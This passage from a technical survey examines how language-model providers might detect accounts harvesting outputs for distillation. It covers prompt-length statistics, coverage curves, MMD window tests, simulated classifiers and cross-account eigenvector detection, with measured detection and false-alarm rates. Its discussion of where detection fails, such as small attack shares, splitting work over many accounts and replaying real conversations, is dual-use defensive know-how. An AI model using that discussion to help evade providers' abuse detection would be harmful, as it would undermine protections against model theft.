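A histogram of prompt lengths is easier to compute than a template, and it doesn't require storing any text. Providers usually count length in tokens, and because lengths vary widely, they need bins that get wider as length increases (100 to 200 tokens, 200 to 400, and so on). They can measure the spread as the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. A script that wraps short maths questions in a fixed instruction might produce a single narrow peak, with nearly all prompts between 60 and 80 tokens.

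To compare that account with a reference, a provider can use the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FineServe*, apply it to request counts, but it works for lengths in the same way:

D = maxₓ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|,

where F₁(x) is the share of the account's prompts that are at most x tokens long and F₂(x) is the same share in the reference traffic. If all the account's prompts are at most 80 tokens long and only 15% of the reference prompts are, then D is at least 0.85. D runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that don't overlap.

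D doesn't measure how far apart the lengths are. If half of an account's prompts grow from 100 tokens to 110, D between the old and new lengths is 0.5, and it would still be 0.5 if they grew to 10,000. Zhang and colleagues therefore also use the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance that values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 5 tokens in the first case and 4,950 in the second.

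At a provider's scale, the size of D matters more than its p-value, because even very small differences are significant. With 1,000 prompts on each side, a D of about 0.06 is significant at the 5% level, and with 100,000 on each side, 0.006 is enough. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with standard curves fitted to the gaps between requests on Alibaba Cloud. The samples were so large that the test rejected every curve, including the good fits.

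The ordinary length of a prompt depends heavily on the service. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) accompanies the release of records of 6.12 billion requests that about 315,000 users sent to one hosting platform between April 2025 and April 2026. Inputs ranged from roughly 100 to 100,000 tokens, and the monthly median stayed in the thousands all year. Dividing total tokens by requests gives a mean of about 5,800 input tokens and 410 output tokens. A 70-token maths prompt would be unusually short there, though it would probably look normal on a consumer chat service.

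Xiang and colleagues studied 3.54 billion requests to Alibaba Cloud's models. For general-purpose models, a combination of two long-tailed distributions, the Pareto and the log-normal, fit input lengths well. The fit was worse for specialised services, where many requests share a system prompt or template. Average input length also varied by a factor of up to 1.63 during the day.

For one of these models, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. A reference histogram for that model mostly reflects those 29 clients, so many of the others would probably have a large D without doing anything unusual. Some of the largest clients also kept very stable average lengths for two days. In an image-and-text service, one of the biggest clients sent only images of the same size for 24 hours.

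A narrow peak in input lengths isn't evidence of distillation by itself. Zhang and colleagues classified 100,000 requests from a commercial platform by subject. Law, science, finance, health and social requests all had narrow peaks at particular input lengths, probably because ordinary products use prompt templates.

A provider also has to decide which tokens to count, because coding agents resend their whole history at every step. According to *TraceLab* (2026), the median step by a Claude coding agent included 126,000 tokens of earlier text and 857 new ones. Such a request is among the longest in the traffic if the provider counts every token, but fairly short if it counts only the new ones.

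Length does carry some information about what a prompt is for. Pouryousef and colleagues, in the study of encrypted traffic, trained a classifier to sort prompts into six categories using only the request packets, which mostly reveal how long the prompt is. It was right 51.7% of the time on prompts it hadn't seen, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Summarisation prompts were much the longest, with a median of 1,388 bytes against 283 for the next category. Recognising those perfectly and guessing among the other five would give only 33%, so length must have helped with other categories too. But the test used just 60 prompts, ten per category, and different summarisation prompts could easily have been shorter. (The study's headline figure of 76.7% for prompt categories doesn't come from prompt length alone.)

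Prompt length is useful as a first check that takes little compute, or for comparing accounts when the provider keeps token counts but deletes the text. It is less useful for guessing a prompt's category, because a provider that has the text can read it.

### Sweeps, coverage and repeats

The simplest harvesting script reads a file of questions from top to bottom. If that file is a public dataset the provider also has, the provider can look up each prompt's row number and calculate the rank correlation between row number and arrival time. The correlation is 1 if the prompts arrive in file order and close to 0 if they were shuffled. Without the file, the provider can look for some other sorted order. A patent on detecting automated searches, reproduced on USPTO.report, lists queries arriving in alphabetical order as one feature. Ten different prompts would arrive in alphabetical order by chance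 about one time in 3.6 million.

Some scripts work through a grid of topics instead. With 20 subjects, 10 levels of difficulty and 5 question formats, the grid has 1,000 cells. If the script loops through them in order, it sends 50 requests on one subject, then 50 on the next. Shuffling the list removes that pattern, but the account still eventually covers the same cells.

A coverage curve measures this second property by plotting the number of different cells visited after n requests. A sweep of the grid visits 1,000 cells in 1,000 requests. Random picks would reach about 632, using the formula M(1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ) with M and n both equal to 1,000. An ordinary account would probably reach far fewer, because people and products return to the same subjects. If it sent 80% of its requests to 50 favourite cells and spread the rest evenly, it would cover about 230. The repeat rate, which is the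 share of requests that land in a cell the account has already visited, is 0% for the sweep, 37% for the random picks and 77% for the ordinary account in this example.

In practice, the provider doesn't have the harvester's grid and has to make its own, usually by clustering embeddings. The size of the clusters matters as much as it does for slot variety. If they are very small, almost every request falls in a cluster that is new to the account, and if they are very large, every account reaches all of them within a day.

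Repeats are also ambiguous. A harvester may ask each question several times and keep the best answer, which raises the repeat rate. A company testing a model on a benchmark covers every question once, just as a harvester would. If it reruns the benchmark every night, every request from the second night on is a repeat, and its coverage curve goes flat. That pattern could help a provider clear a company that tests regularly, but not one that runs the test only once.

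### Single requests and conversations

Someone harvesting answers to a list of questions sends standalone requests, while a person chatting with a model builds on its earlier replies. A provider that stores the text can check whether a prompt contains the model's previous reply.

Nixon and colleagues linked requests into conversations using token counts alone, because their records contain no text. For each request, they considered only those of the same user's last ten requests that went to the same model and type of endpoint. One of these could be the previous turn only if its input and output together were shorter than the new input, since the input of a continued conversation has to contain both. Among the requests that passed this test, they picked the one whose combined length was closest to that of the new input. This method will sometimes link unrelated requests whose lengths happen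 to fit, so it is better for estimating how common conversations are than for judging one account.

Single requests are normal in API traffic. In 12 hours of requests to DeepSeek-R1 on Alibaba Cloud, Xiang and colleagues identified 188,986 of about 1.96 million requests, just under 10%, as parts of conversations. The true share is probably higher because the 12-hour window cut some conversations short, but it would have to be several times higher for single requests to be unusual.

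Providers already check whether a new prompt begins the same way as recent text, so that they can reuse the stored, processed form of that text and save computing. In the workloads that *DualMap* (2026) examined, 48% of conversation requests shared at least half their text with the start of an earlier request. For requests from tools and agents, the figure was 76%, largely because of repeated system and tool prompts.

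So a high reuse figure can come from either a template or a conversation. The two should look different over several requests, because a template's shared opening stays the same length, while a conversation's grows with each turn and includes the model's own answers. Telling them apart requires logs of individual requests, since an average reuse rate hides the difference.

Conversations can also be automated or used for harvesting. The honeypot received 144 requests in which a script told the model to remember a word or asked for the word back. Someone copying a model's agent skills needs long chains of steps, each built on the last. The campaign Anthropic attributed to Alibaba focused partly on this kind of work, so many of its requests may have looked like *TraceLab*'s coding sessions with one extra prompt attached.

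### Marks left by prompt generators

The source of the questions affects most of these measurements. Self-Instruct, published in 2022, is the best-known early method for generating them automatically. It starts with 175 tasks written by people. In each round, a model is given eight example tasks, six from that original set, and writes new ones. The method discards a new task if its wording overlaps too much with an existing one. The cutoff is 0.7 on a score based on the longest sequence of words the two tasks share. The original project collected about 52,000 instructions this way.

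This process should leave two different patterns in the traffic. The requests that generate tasks share a template and draw on a small pool of examples, so each of the 175 original tasks appears in about 3.4% of them. The requests that answer the tasks have almost no near-duplicates above the cutoff, whereas ordinary traffic has many. A provider that plotted each prompt's similarity to its nearest neighbour might see the distribution stop abruptly near 0.7. If the harvester generates the tasks with a different model, the provider sees only the requests that answer them.

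Topic measurements can easily miss prompts of this kind. Alpaca, a dataset built with a variant of Self-Instruct, covers a broad mix of everyday tasks, and Khilar's main test caught simulated Alpaca campaigns in only 1% of the development weeks.

Later methods often start from existing material. MetaMathQA rewrites maths questions from earlier datasets, which creates families of prompts with the same numbers and nearly the same story. Khilar's idea about missing near-duplicates may have failed partly because this generated set has plenty of them. Magicoder's pipeline gives a model fragments of open-source code and has it write a programming problem inspired by each one. Its prompts should be more varied, but they are all about programming.

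The campaigns that Anthropic described in 2026 suggest that some operators have moved away from invented questions. Xiaomi allegedly replayed its own users' saved conversations. A test for generated questions would not detect this, so the best clue in the prompts may be an odd mixture of different people's work within one account, as with Moonshot's relay. For Zhipu's alleged cleaning requests, a provider could instead look for long input passages in its own model's style.

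## Can one account or one batch of traffic be tested against ordinary use?

To use a measurement such as template entropy as a test, a provider has to decide how unusual a value must be to count as suspicious. The usual approach is to collect traffic that is probably organic, measure how much it varies, and flag anything outside that range. Researchers built detectors this way for image classifiers several years before chatbot distillation became common, and those detectors are still the standard starting point.

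### Two detectors built for images

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector meant to protect image classifiers from attackers who copy them by submitting many pictures and recording the labels. The detector measures how far each new picture from a client is from the closest of that client's earlier pictures. An ordinary client's distances should roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the detector raises an alarm when they depart too far from it.

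PRADA relied on the fact that attackers at the time had few real pictures and generated the rest. One attack made new pictures by raising or lowering the value of every pixel in each existing picture by the same small amount. Each new picture was therefore almost exactly the same distance from its original, so the distances would have clustered around one value. Juuti and colleagues reported that PRADA detected every extraction attack then known, with no false positives.

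Zhanyuan Zhang, Yizheng Chen and David Wagner published SEAT in 2021. It uses a neural network trained to recognise similar pictures and flags an account that sends too many pairs of them. In its original tests, SEAT wrongly flagged fewer than 0.05% of benign accounts across 13 sets of image queries. Attackers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts.

Neither detector worked on text when Liu and colleagues kept its original scoring. PRADA flagged a slightly higher share of benign streams (51.6%) than of attackers (49.0%), and SEAT flagged 14.3% of benign users and 15.0% of attackers. These rates are so close that an alarm from either detector is almost no evidence of an attack.

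The likely reason is that people who harvest text take sentences from Wikipedia or questions from an existing dataset, rather than making prompts by slightly changing earlier ones. The distances between these prompts are much like those between anyone's sentences. Distances between ordinary texts also don't reliably form a bell curve, which would explain PRADA's false alarms.

Liu and colleagues also built versions of both detectors that use text embeddings and set their thresholds from organic prompts. When they flagged windows with too few similar pairs as well as those with too many, the detection rate of SEAT's method on windows made up entirely of attack prompts rose from 64.3% to 100%, but its false-positive rate also rose, from 7.0% to 13.0%. The prompts in about a third of the all-attack windows were therefore less repetitive than organic ones, as one would expect if harvesters avoid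 asking the same thing twice.

### Why one prompt is too little to judge

A provider could avoid windows by giving each prompt a suspicion score. Liu and colleagues tried this with two existing methods, DATE and Mahalanobis distance. DATE is a language model trained to detect text that differs from its training examples. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a prompt's embedding is from the centre of the organic ones, adjusted for how much organic prompts vary in each direction.

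AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack prompt scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen organic one, so random guessing gives 50%. DATE scored 49.5% and Mahalanobis distance 70.1%. Mahalanobis distance had scored between 97.6% and 99.8% in its original use, which was spotting requests that a virtual assistant wasn't built to handle. Unlike those, most harvesting prompts look like ordinary requests.

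A small difference can become obvious when there are enough prompts. Suppose 4% of a harvester's prompts are about probability, compared with 2% of organic ones. If a prompt is about probability, the odds that it came from a harvester double, but if only one prompt in a thousand comes from a harvester, the chance is still only about one in 500. A window of 1,500 organic prompts should contain about 30 probability questions, and usually between 20 and 40. A harvester's window of the same size should contain about 60, which would be very hard to explain by chance if the prompts were organic. With only 100 prompts, the expected counts are two for organic traffic and four for a harvester, and an organic window would contain at least four about one time in seven.

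### The MMD test, step by step

Liu and colleagues' own detector compares whole windows using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a general statistical method for checking whether two samples come from the same distribution. It works as follows:

1. A small language model converts each prompt into an embedding, scaled to length one.
2. The provider splits its past organic prompts into a reference pool (80%) and a set for checking the false-positive rate (20%).
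3. A function called a kernel gives any two embeddings a similarity between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues use k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the embeddings and σ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. They set σ from the median distance between organic prompts and average the results for half, one, two and four times that value.
4. The detector compares the incoming window with a batch of the same size from the reference pool, using the formula below.
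5. It repeats the comparison with 20 reference batches and averages the results to give the window's score.
6. To set the threshold, it compares 1,000 pairs of organic batches with each other and takes the 95th percentile. This step needs no examples of attacks.
7. It flags the window if the score is above the threshold.

For a reference batch X of m prompts and a window Y of n prompts, the formula is

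MMD²(X, Y) = [1 / m(m − 1)] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / n(n − 1)] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / mn] Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

MMD² adds the average similarity within the reference batch to the average similarity within the window, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two. If both come from the same source, a prompt is on average as similar to those in the other batch as to those in its own, so the result is close to zero. If the averages are 0.50 within the reference batch, 0.60 within the window and 0.48 between them, MMD² is 0.50 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.48 = 0.14.

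The test doesn't separate a prompt's template from the text that fills it. A long shared instruction and a shared subject both move all the embeddings in the same direction, so a high score could come from either.

A threshold at the 95th percentile should produce about 5% false positives, but Liu and colleagues measured far fewer. Most of the difference seems to come from step 5. The threshold is based on single comparisons, whereas a window's score is the average of 20 comparisons, which varies less. Their false-positive rate was 5.3% with one reference batch per window and fell to 0.3% with five.

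### Results on the benchmark

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 pairs of datasets, each with one set of attack prompts and one of organic prompts. The attack prompts came from four published extraction methods. For each pair, they drew 50 organic windows, 50 attack windows and 50 windows at each of several mixtures. Each window contained 1,500 prompts. They did this three times with different random samples. The table also includes their adapted versions of the older detectors.

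| Detector | False positives | Detected at 5% attack prompts | At 10% | At 25% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| DATE | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% | 99.3% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance caught more of the windows with 5% attack prompts than MMD did, but a provider that checked 10,000 organic windows a day would get about 1,420 false alarms from it and about 30 from MMD. MMD's false alarm rate of 0.3% is a rough estimate, since it corresponds to about six false alarms in 2,100 organic windows. MMD is also fairly quick to run, taking about 1.3 seconds per window in one timing test that included calibration.

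The result at 5% is the least stable, ranging from 52.0% to 72.1% across the five embedding models Liu and colleagues tried. It also depended on the attack. Templated and medical prompts were easier to catch than text derived from Wikipedia, which was close in meaning to some of the organic prompts.

The detection rate drops sharply when windows are small and attack prompts make up only a small share of them. Liu and colleagues measured this on five of the 14 pairs. When attack prompts made up 5% of the window, the detection rate fell from 74.4% in windows of 1,500 prompts to 1.2% in windows of 100.

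The fall is so steep because, when attack prompts make up a share ρ of a window, the expected value of MMD² is ρ² times its value for a window of only attack prompts. A 5% share leaves 1/400 of the signal. The random noise in the score shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the window size, so the signal-to-noise ratio depends on n × ρ².

| Prompts in window (n) | Attack share (ρ) | n × ρ² | Detection rate |
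|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 10% | 15 | 93.6% |
| 1,500 | 5% | 3.75 | 74.4% |
| 100 | 10% | 1 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 5% | 0.25 | 1.2% |

By the same arithmetic, a 1% share would need a window of 37,500 prompts to be as detectable as a 5% share in 1,500. When at least half the prompts came from the attacker, the detection rate stayed near 100% even in windows of 100. An account used only for harvesting might therefore be detectable after 100 prompts, if its prompts differ from organic ones as clearly as those in the benchmark did.

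### Why the benchmark flatters the test

Each organic set in the benchmark was narrow. In one pair, the organic prompts were questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and the attack prompts were SQuAD questions wrapped in an extraction template. The detector could separate the two just by checking for a template, but any translation app also puts its prompts in a template. In other pairs, the attack prompts were text derived from Wikipedia, and the organic set was a single collection of film reviews, news articles or hate speech.

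Liu and colleagues sensibly took organic prompts from the task that the attacked model performed, where such data existed. If a model only classifies film reviews, its customers should be sending film reviews, and an encyclopedia sentence is out of place. But the provider of a general-purpose model gets reviews, encyclopedia sentences and templated questions from ordinary customers every day. Its reference pool already contains text like the attacker's, so the difference that MMD measures should be smaller.

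The organic windows also make the test look good, because each was a random sample from the same dataset as the reference pool and could differ from the pool only by chance. Real accounts are not random samples of a provider's traffic. A company that sends only invoices would be far from the average in every window. The 0.3% false-positive rate therefore applies to randomly sampled prompts from one dataset, and is very weak evidence of how often the test would flag a real customer.

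Khilar re-tested MMD on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, treating each anonymised network address as an account and each week's traffic as one window. Khilar then replaced 50 ordinary accounts with simulated harvesting accounts, each sending about as many prompts as a typical user. Together they sent about 1,640 prompts a week, which was at least 14% of every window. This test should have been fairly easy, because MMD caught nearly everything at a 10% share on Liu and colleagues' benchmark.

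MMD detected 60% of the campaigns that used MetaMathQA's generated maths questions, 32% of those that used Magicoder's programming problems, and only 1% of those that used Alpaca's broad mixture of tasks. Its false alarm rate was 11.6%, against a target of 1%. For a test that runs once a week, that means about six false alarms a year instead of one every two years.

The false alarms didn't inflate the 60%, because Khilar counted a detection only if the test fired with the campaign present and not without it. When Khilar chose the threshold afterwards, so that exactly 1% of the campaign-free windows triggered the test, MMD still caught 58% of the maths campaigns. This suggests that MMD is reasonably good at ranking windows by how suspicious they are, and that setting the threshold is the larger problem. A provider can't set it this way, because that requires knowing which future weeks will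 be free of campaigns.

Khilar found that later weeks contained more extreme users than any of the weeks used for calibration. The subjects people asked about drifted, and the number of active accounts changed from week to week. Thresholds set once on early weeks raised false alarms in 12% of later campaign-free weeks. To fix this, Khilar set thresholds from whole past weeks and compared each week with recent traffic. That was enough for one of Khilar's own tests, which looks for groups of similar accounts, but MMD's false-alarm rate was still 11.6% after the change.

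This also limits how much a provider can gain from larger windows. More prompts reduce the random noise in a comparison but not the real differences between one week and the next, so a large enough window will make ordinary drift detectable. The 37,500-prompt window could in principle reveal a 1% share, but it might well reveal changes in use during exam season first.

Testing accounts one at a time did even worse in Khilar's experiment. It caught at most 1% of campaigns and had a false-alarm rate of 5.3%. Each harvesting account sent only about 33 prompts a week, so the test had very little data.

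The re-test covers only 24 weeks of consumer chat, and Khilar used a different embedding model from the one in Liu and colleagues' main experiment. Business traffic might vary less because the same programs run every day, or more because one large customer can change its product overnight. The 11.6% is therefore not a forecast for any particular provider, but it is good evidence that the 0.3% won't carry over to real traffic. Both experiments also assume a clean reference pool and a harvester who isn't trying to evade the test, and MMD does worse if either assumption fails.

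### A classifier trained on simulated sessions

Another option is to train a classifier on labelled examples of both kinds of traffic. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, knew of no public dataset of this kind and thinks providers have strong reasons not to release one, because it would reveal how much abuse got through and show attackers which signs to avoid. Lee therefore simulated the traffic of a fictional company, Five Elements Inc., including coordinated campaigns and the company's responses to them.

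The unit here is a session, meaning one period of use by one account. The table shows some of the settings for a harvester mid-campaign and for an honest heavy user.

| Feature of a session | Simulated harvester | Simulated heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of prompt structure | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Spread of prompt perplexity | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| New topic coverage | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Average gap between requests | 3 seconds | 12 seconds |
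| Spread of those gaps | 8 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Share of use through the API | 95% | 25% |
| Requests | 33 | 25 |
| Total tokens | 1,800 | 3,000 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Prompts built on one template should have similar perplexity, so the harvester's values have a small spread. The other differences also fit a script that repeats one structure, moves steadily through new topics and sends requests at fairly regular intervals.

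All of these numbers are assumptions that Lee set by hand from domain knowledge and published estimates, and Lee calls the simulation's parameter values illustrative. A classifier trained on the simulated sessions can show how easy the assumed differences are to find, but it can't show that real harvesters differ from real customers in these ways.

Some of the settings look unrealistic. The harvester uses 1,800 tokens over 33 requests, or about 55 per request, apparently including the answer. A worked solution to a single maths problem could easily be longer than that, and the average on the hosting platform that Nixon and colleagues studied was over 6,000 tokens per request. Lee also simulated developers and businesses, but the published comparison is with an honest user who mostly uses the chat interface. A company's nightly batch job would probably look more like the harvester in most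 rows of the table.

Lee's classifier is a set of decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors of the trees before it. Its inputs include the features above, a seven-day history of the account, and signs such as shared network addresses and devices, so its results reflect more than prompt structure. Lee left out a ready-made flag for template use, reasoning that a real provider would have to learn that pattern from raw measurements.

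Lee scored the classifier by average precision. This metric ranks sessions from most to least suspicious, calculates the share of malicious sessions among those ranked so far at each point in the list, and summarises those shares in one number. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the same as the overall share of malicious sessions, which was 0.032 (3.2%) here.

The same classifier, tested on the same sessions, scored 0.993 against the simulation's true labels and 0.609 against the labels that investigators would eventually confirm. It scored 0.313 against the labels an operator would normally have, which come from account suspensions and contain mistakes and delays.

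Missing labels can lower the score this much because they make correct flags look like mistakes. In Lee's simulation, investigators identify only 10% of distillation sessions, with a median delay of about 90 days. Suppose a detector flags 100 sessions and 90 of them are distillation. If the provider's records identify only nine of those 90, the detector's precision appears to be 9% instead of 90%.

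Lee concludes that the classifier is more accurate than the labels used to grade it. That is right for the simulation, where Lee knows the truth, but a real provider could not tell from a score of 0.313 alone whether it had a poor detector or a good detector and poor records. To find out, it would have to thoroughly investigate a random sample of sessions, including ones the detector had not flagged.

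The 0.993 figure also covers eight kinds of abuse together, and some, such as attempts to overload the service, are much easier to spot than distillation. For distillation alone, average precision against the true labels was 0.79. When the classifier had to pick the most likely category for each session, it nearly always picked "benign" and almost never distillation, because benign sessions were so common. Lee got better results by giving each category its own threshold and requiring stronger evidence before calling a session benign. Even so, Lee calls the scores against true labels "an optimistic ceiling".

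### Estimating the scripted share without labels

A provider that only wants to know how much of its traffic comes from scripts may not need labels at all. Herley (2026), in *Estimating the Amount of Script-generated Traffic in a Mixture*, treats the observed traffic as a mixture:

Observed = α · Clean + (1 − α) · Bot,

where α is the share that comes from real users. The aim is to estimate α without knowing which requests are which. To do this, the provider needs two features of the traffic that are independent among real users. Herley's example is geography and time, if the mix of countries that users come from stays the same from one period to another.

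The approach grew out of research on password guessing. Herley and Schechter (2019), in *Distinguishing Attacks from Legitimate Authentication Traffic at Scale*, applied the same equation to login attempts. If the provider knows α and the clean distribution, the odds that traffic with some feature x is abusive are

Observed(x) / (α · Clean(x)) − 1.

The clean distribution is difficult to estimate. Herley, in *Automated Detection of Automated Traffic*, does so by finding traffic that attackers have left alone.

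In an invented example, a chat service gets 1,000 requests, and the length of real users' prompts doesn't depend on the time of day.

| | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 360 | 240 |
| Night | 120 | 280 |

If no scripts run during the day, real users send three short prompts for every two long ones, as in the daytime traffic. At that ratio, the 120 short prompts at night should come with 80 long ones, but there are 280. The other 200 are unexplained, so the odds that a script sent a given long prompt at night are 200 to 80, or 2.5 to 1.

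Herley's 2026 method uses this reasoning to put an upper limit on the clean traffic. When two features are independent, each row of the table is a multiple of every other row, which means the table has rank one. The clean traffic must have this form, and it can't exceed the observed count in any cell, because the scripts can't have sent a negative number of requests. The largest rank-one table that fits under the observed counts therefore gives the upper limit. In the example, that table contains 360, 240, 120 and 80, which add up to 800. At most 80% of the traffic is clean, so scripts sent at least 20%.

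The true scripted share can be much higher than this minimum. Suppose the same 800 clean requests arrive, but the scripts spread their 200 evenly over the four cells. The counts become 410, 290, 170 and 130, and the largest rank-one table that fits under them adds up to about 990. The method would then guarantee only that scripts sent at least about 1% of the requests, even though they sent 20%.

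Random variation keeps even a perfectly clean sample of real data from having exactly rank one, so Herley derives confidence intervals to avoid mistaking that variation for scripts. On data from Twitter (now X), the method estimated that over 90% of the followers of popular accounts on sale in an open marketplace were bots. For academic conferences and well-known researchers, the figure was below 20%. Herley also checked the method on mixtures of accounts with known proportions.

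The independence assumption does not always hold for language model traffic. The invented example would fail on the Alibaba Cloud service whose average prompt length changed during the day, because the method could mistake an ordinary daily rhythm for scripted traffic. Comparing the mix of countries at the same hour in different weeks might be safer, at least outside holidays and product launches.

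Herley designed the method for scripts that pose as people, so it suits consumer chat services better than APIs, where software legitimately sends most of the requests. A chat provider could use it to check whether a period of past traffic is clean enough to serve as the reference pool for a test like MMD. The method can't distinguish a harvester's script from any other script. The provider would also need other evidence to find the accounts that sent the scripted traffic.

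## Can a campaign split across many accounts be found from its prompts?

Testing accounts one at a time catches almost nothing once a harvester spreads the work thinly across many accounts, so the provider has to look for features the accounts share. The simplest is a prompt template that appears in many of the accounts.

Anthropic was already finding coordinated accounts in roughly this way in 2024, though not in distillation cases. *Clio* (2024) describes the company's tool of the same name, which summarises conversations and groups those with similar meanings. One large group came from many accounts that used "an identical complex prompt structure" to draw Claude into explicit role-play. Another came from many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the keyword conversations broke the rules individually, but investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinated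 and removed them. Several of the attempts used formats that simple string matching would have missed. Staff reviewed each suspicious group before Anthropic acted on it.

### Weighing a shared template by its rarity

Two accounts that share a template may have nothing else in common. "You are a helpful assistant" opens prompts in a great many unrelated products. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, dealt with the same problem on Twitter. They linked accounts that shared traces such as images, hashtags or usernames. Their method can give popular traces less weight, because it isn't suspicious if many accounts mention the same celebrity. For templates, a natural weight is

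w = −log₂ p,

where p is the share of accounts that use the template. A template used by 1 account in 100,000 gets 16.6 bits, and one used by 1 in 10 gets 3.3. Among a million accounts, the rare template connects ten accounts, or 45 pairs, which a person could check in an afternoon. The common one connects 100,000 accounts and about 5 billion pairs.

When two accounts share several templates, the provider can add up the weights only if the templates are independent. Ten templates from the same open-source library tend to appear together, so adding their weights would count one coincidence ten times.

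A large campaign also makes its own template look common. Suppose the 3,500 accounts in Alibaba's alleged campaign were among a million active accounts. Their fixed prompt would be used by 0.35% of accounts and have a weight of only 8.2 bits. The provider can avoid this by calculating p from an earlier period, when hardly anyone used the prompt. A template that goes from almost no accounts to thousands in a few weeks is worth investigating whatever its weight, although a popular new app could cause the same jump.

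The provider then has to turn linked pairs into groups. Pacheco and colleagues put all accounts that are connected, directly or through others, into one group. In their study of Twitter accounts that passed usernames around, this produced one group of 722 accounts, which they split into 13 smaller ones with a second method. Language model providers should expect the same problem, because a few shared accounts, like those Anthropic found carrying requests from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, could merge three companies' campaigns into one group.

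A rare template is good evidence that the prompts have a common source, but that source could be a tutorial or software that unrelated people used. Khilar writes that a fixed prompt linked the Alibaba accounts. Anthropic's report describes the prompt but doesn't say that it linked the accounts, and payment or network data may have linked them first.

Linking accounts by template also works only if they share wording. If the accounts all collect maths solutions but phrase their requests differently, the provider has to compare what they ask about.

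### Fifty accounts hidden among real users

The most thorough public test of that idea is Khilar's October 2026 study of query monitoring, which also included the re-test of MMD on WildChat. It assumes that payment and network details don't link the accounts, so the provider has only the prompts to work from.

The set-up is the same as in that re-test, with 50 colluding accounts hidden among real users and none busier than an ordinary user. In the main campaign, the prompts come from MetaMathQA, the set of generated maths questions. The detector examines a week of traffic from up to a few hundred accounts to determine whether it contains a group whose prompts are unusual when taken together.

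This is an easier problem than a real provider faces, because the colluders made up at least 14% of every window and up to half of some. The results below on larger populations are much worse.

### From prompts to a table of similar accounts

The detector starts by giving each account a fingerprint of the topics it keeps returning to. It converts every prompt to an embedding and applies 300 random probes. Each probe turns a prompt into an arrow of length one, whose direction depends on where the prompt lies among the embeddings. Prompts with similar meanings get arrows that point in nearly the same direction. For each probe, the fingerprint holds the sum of the account's arrows:

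ρ(ω) = Σₖ exp(−i ω · φ(xₖ)),

where φ(xₖ) is the embedding of the account's k-th prompt and ω is the probe. If an account sends 33 prompts on one narrow topic, the arrows line up and their sum has a length of almost 33. If its topics are scattered, most of the arrows cancel, and the length is typically about √33, or 5.7.

The probe determines how close two prompts must be for their arrows to line up. Any two maths questions are close enough with a coarse probe, but only near-duplicates are with a fine one.

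Some topics are always popular, so two accounts aren't suspicious just because they both ask about them. The detector therefore subtracts the sum that the same number of average prompts from the previous four weeks would give. It then rescales the result so that ordinary random variation is equally large in every direction. The resulting list of r numbers, written as y, is the account's deviation from normal traffic. If the account's prompts are a random sample of traffic from those four weeks, y is only noise.

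Next, the detector builds a table with one row and one column per account. The entry for accounts a and b is

C(a, b) = y_a · y_b / r,

which is large if both accounts deviate from normal traffic in the same way, for example by asking far more maths questions than usual. The entries on the diagonal compare each account with itself, so they measure how unusual the account is on its own.

Finally, the detector computes the table's leading eigenvector, which gives each account a weight. Accounts that deviate strongly in the same way get large weights, and the matching eigenvalue measures how strong their common pattern is. Random-matrix theory predicts how large the eigenvalues should get if all the accounts are independent, and a campaign can push one of them above that range. The detector's suspects are the smallest group of accounts that together hold half of the eigenvector's total weight.

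A campaign split across many accounts can be found from its prompts even if no two accounts look much alike. The concentration S of a set of prompts is the squared length of the sum of their arrows, divided by the number of prompts, after the correction for popular topics. S is about 1 for a random sample of normal traffic. Suppose a campaign has S = 26 and splits its prompts randomly over 50 accounts. Each account then has an S of only 1 + 25/50 = 1.5, which many people with a hobby probably exceed, and the link between any two accounts is 25/50 = 0.5. But each account has 49 such links, which add up to 24.5, and adding the account's own 1.5 gives the original 26, so the full pattern is still present, spread over the 1,225 pairs of accounts.

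The calculation is cheap, taking about half a second for 1,000 accounts on one older graphics card.

### The two-scale score

The eigenvector always produces a group of suspects, even in a week without a campaign, so the detector needs a score to decide whether the group is unusual enough to report. Khilar's first detector compares the group's concentration at the two scales:

T = log S_coarse − log S_fine.

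Suppose 50 accounts send varied maths questions, with a concentration of 40 at the coarse scale and 4 at the fine scale. T is then ln(40/4), or about 2.3. A class of students who paste in the same homework question might also have a concentration of 40 at the coarse scale, but 30 at the fine scale, because their prompts are near-duplicates. Their T is only ln(40/30), or about 0.3.

The score seems to respond to any group of accounts that concentrates on a subject ordinary users rarely ask about. The theory behind the score was mostly wrong, because it implied that a harvester that repeated itself would be much harder to catch. Sending four rephrasings of each problem only cut detection from 88% to 80%, and exact repeats cut it from 79% to 73%. The detector also caught 94% of campaigns that put a fixed template in front of every maths question.

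The two-scale test still has the practical advantage of raising fewer false alarms. T is a ratio within one group, so changes that affect both scales, such as a busier week or a drift in popular topics, largely cancel out. On whole weeks of traffic, with a target rate of 1%, the test raised false alarms 0.7% of the time, compared with 11.6% for MMD and 14.2% for a test of traffic volume.

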